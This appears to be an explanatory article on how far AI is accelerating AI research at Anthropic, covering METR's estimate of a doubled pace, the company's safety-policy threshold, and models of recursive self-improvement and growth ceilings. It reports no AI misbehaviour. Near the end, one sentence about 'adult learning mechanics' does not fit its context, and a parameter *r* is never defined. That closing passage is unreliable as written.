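In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to Tadepalli, the index divides the work into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic put the share that Claude leads at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. All of these results are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It did not publish the list of tasks or the individual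 ratings.

The research speedup from a 26% share depends on which work AI takes over. If AI takes over a quarter of the work and the rest takes as long as before, research goes at most a third faster. The gain could be larger if that quarter was holding up everything else.

### The reported doubling at Anthropic

Newer evidence has superseded Anthropic's September finding. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own benchmark index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

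METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by 20% without AI instead of doubling. People still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant.

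Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these quick, informal answers very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole might not move 12 times as fast. If 55% of the work sped up 12-fold and the rest didn't change, the overall pace would only double.

The doubling also depends on the method used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks, and the earlier years may have been unusually slow. Much of the case for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts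 that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by saying that a full account would help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team also disagreed on some points.

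Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic is again the source.

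### Whether a doubled pace means compounding

Anthropic's faster progress could be the start of an explosion, but it could also be a one-time improvement. Suppose AI assistants make every researcher twice as productive and then get no better at research. The pace of progress would double once and stay there. In a compounding process, better models would raise the pace again, to three times the original and then five, without a matching increase in staff or computers.

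Epoch AI found a similar jump in April 2024, when the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore speed up progress by as much as METR estimated for Anthropic, without AI doing most of the research. METR's attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes matters more than the doubling itself, but it is much less certain.

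More data of the same kind may not settle the question. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential but the measure stays finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the approach to a singularity. Growth that is speeding up now can also slow down later, or the reverse. He would therefore like AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The Indian Express mentions three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Those dates are close together, but they don't show how long each model took to develop or how much it contributed to the next.

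METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the assessment. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for that date, but it is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, especially since the forecasters he cites had expected a smaller speed-up.

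Some of the confusion arises because "recursive self-improvement" has two meanings. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says it has not reached that point. Anthropic's research already meets the broader definition, which allows people to do much of the work.

### Fast and low, slow and high

The speed of an explosion says little about its height. A simple equation for growth that levels off is

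d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*.

The number *k* sets how fast *A* grows at first, and *K* is the ceiling. Either can be large while the other is small.

Suppose that one AI system doubles *A* every month but stops at ten times its starting level, perhaps because its training data lack the knowledge needed to go further. A second system starts at the same level and doubles *A* only every five years, but can increase it a millionfold. The fast system reaches its limit within four months and stays ahead for more than 16 years. Then the slow system overtakes it, and after a century the slow system's *A* is 100,000 times higher. Judging by the first year alone would therefore give the wrong answer about which system goes further.

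A fast explosion could end at a modest level for any of the reasons on Ord's list of ceilings, such as a flaw in the first AI or the limits of silicon chips. Its speed would still matter a lot, because a tenfold lead gained in four months could decide a conflict between companies or countries, while the same lead gained over 17 years would leave rivals time to catch up. Slow growth could reach a very high level because people can keep adding researchers, chips and new methods for generations. Even with *r* = 0.5, *A* eventually passes any given level if nothing else stops it.

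The value of reaching either height depends on what *A* measures. In the models based on efficiency, a millionfold increase means a million times as much AI labour from the same computers. That could transform a field in which many researchers can work in parallel, such as software or mathematics. The adult learning mechanics could have a million copies of a competent tutor for the price of one, but he could use only one at a time.
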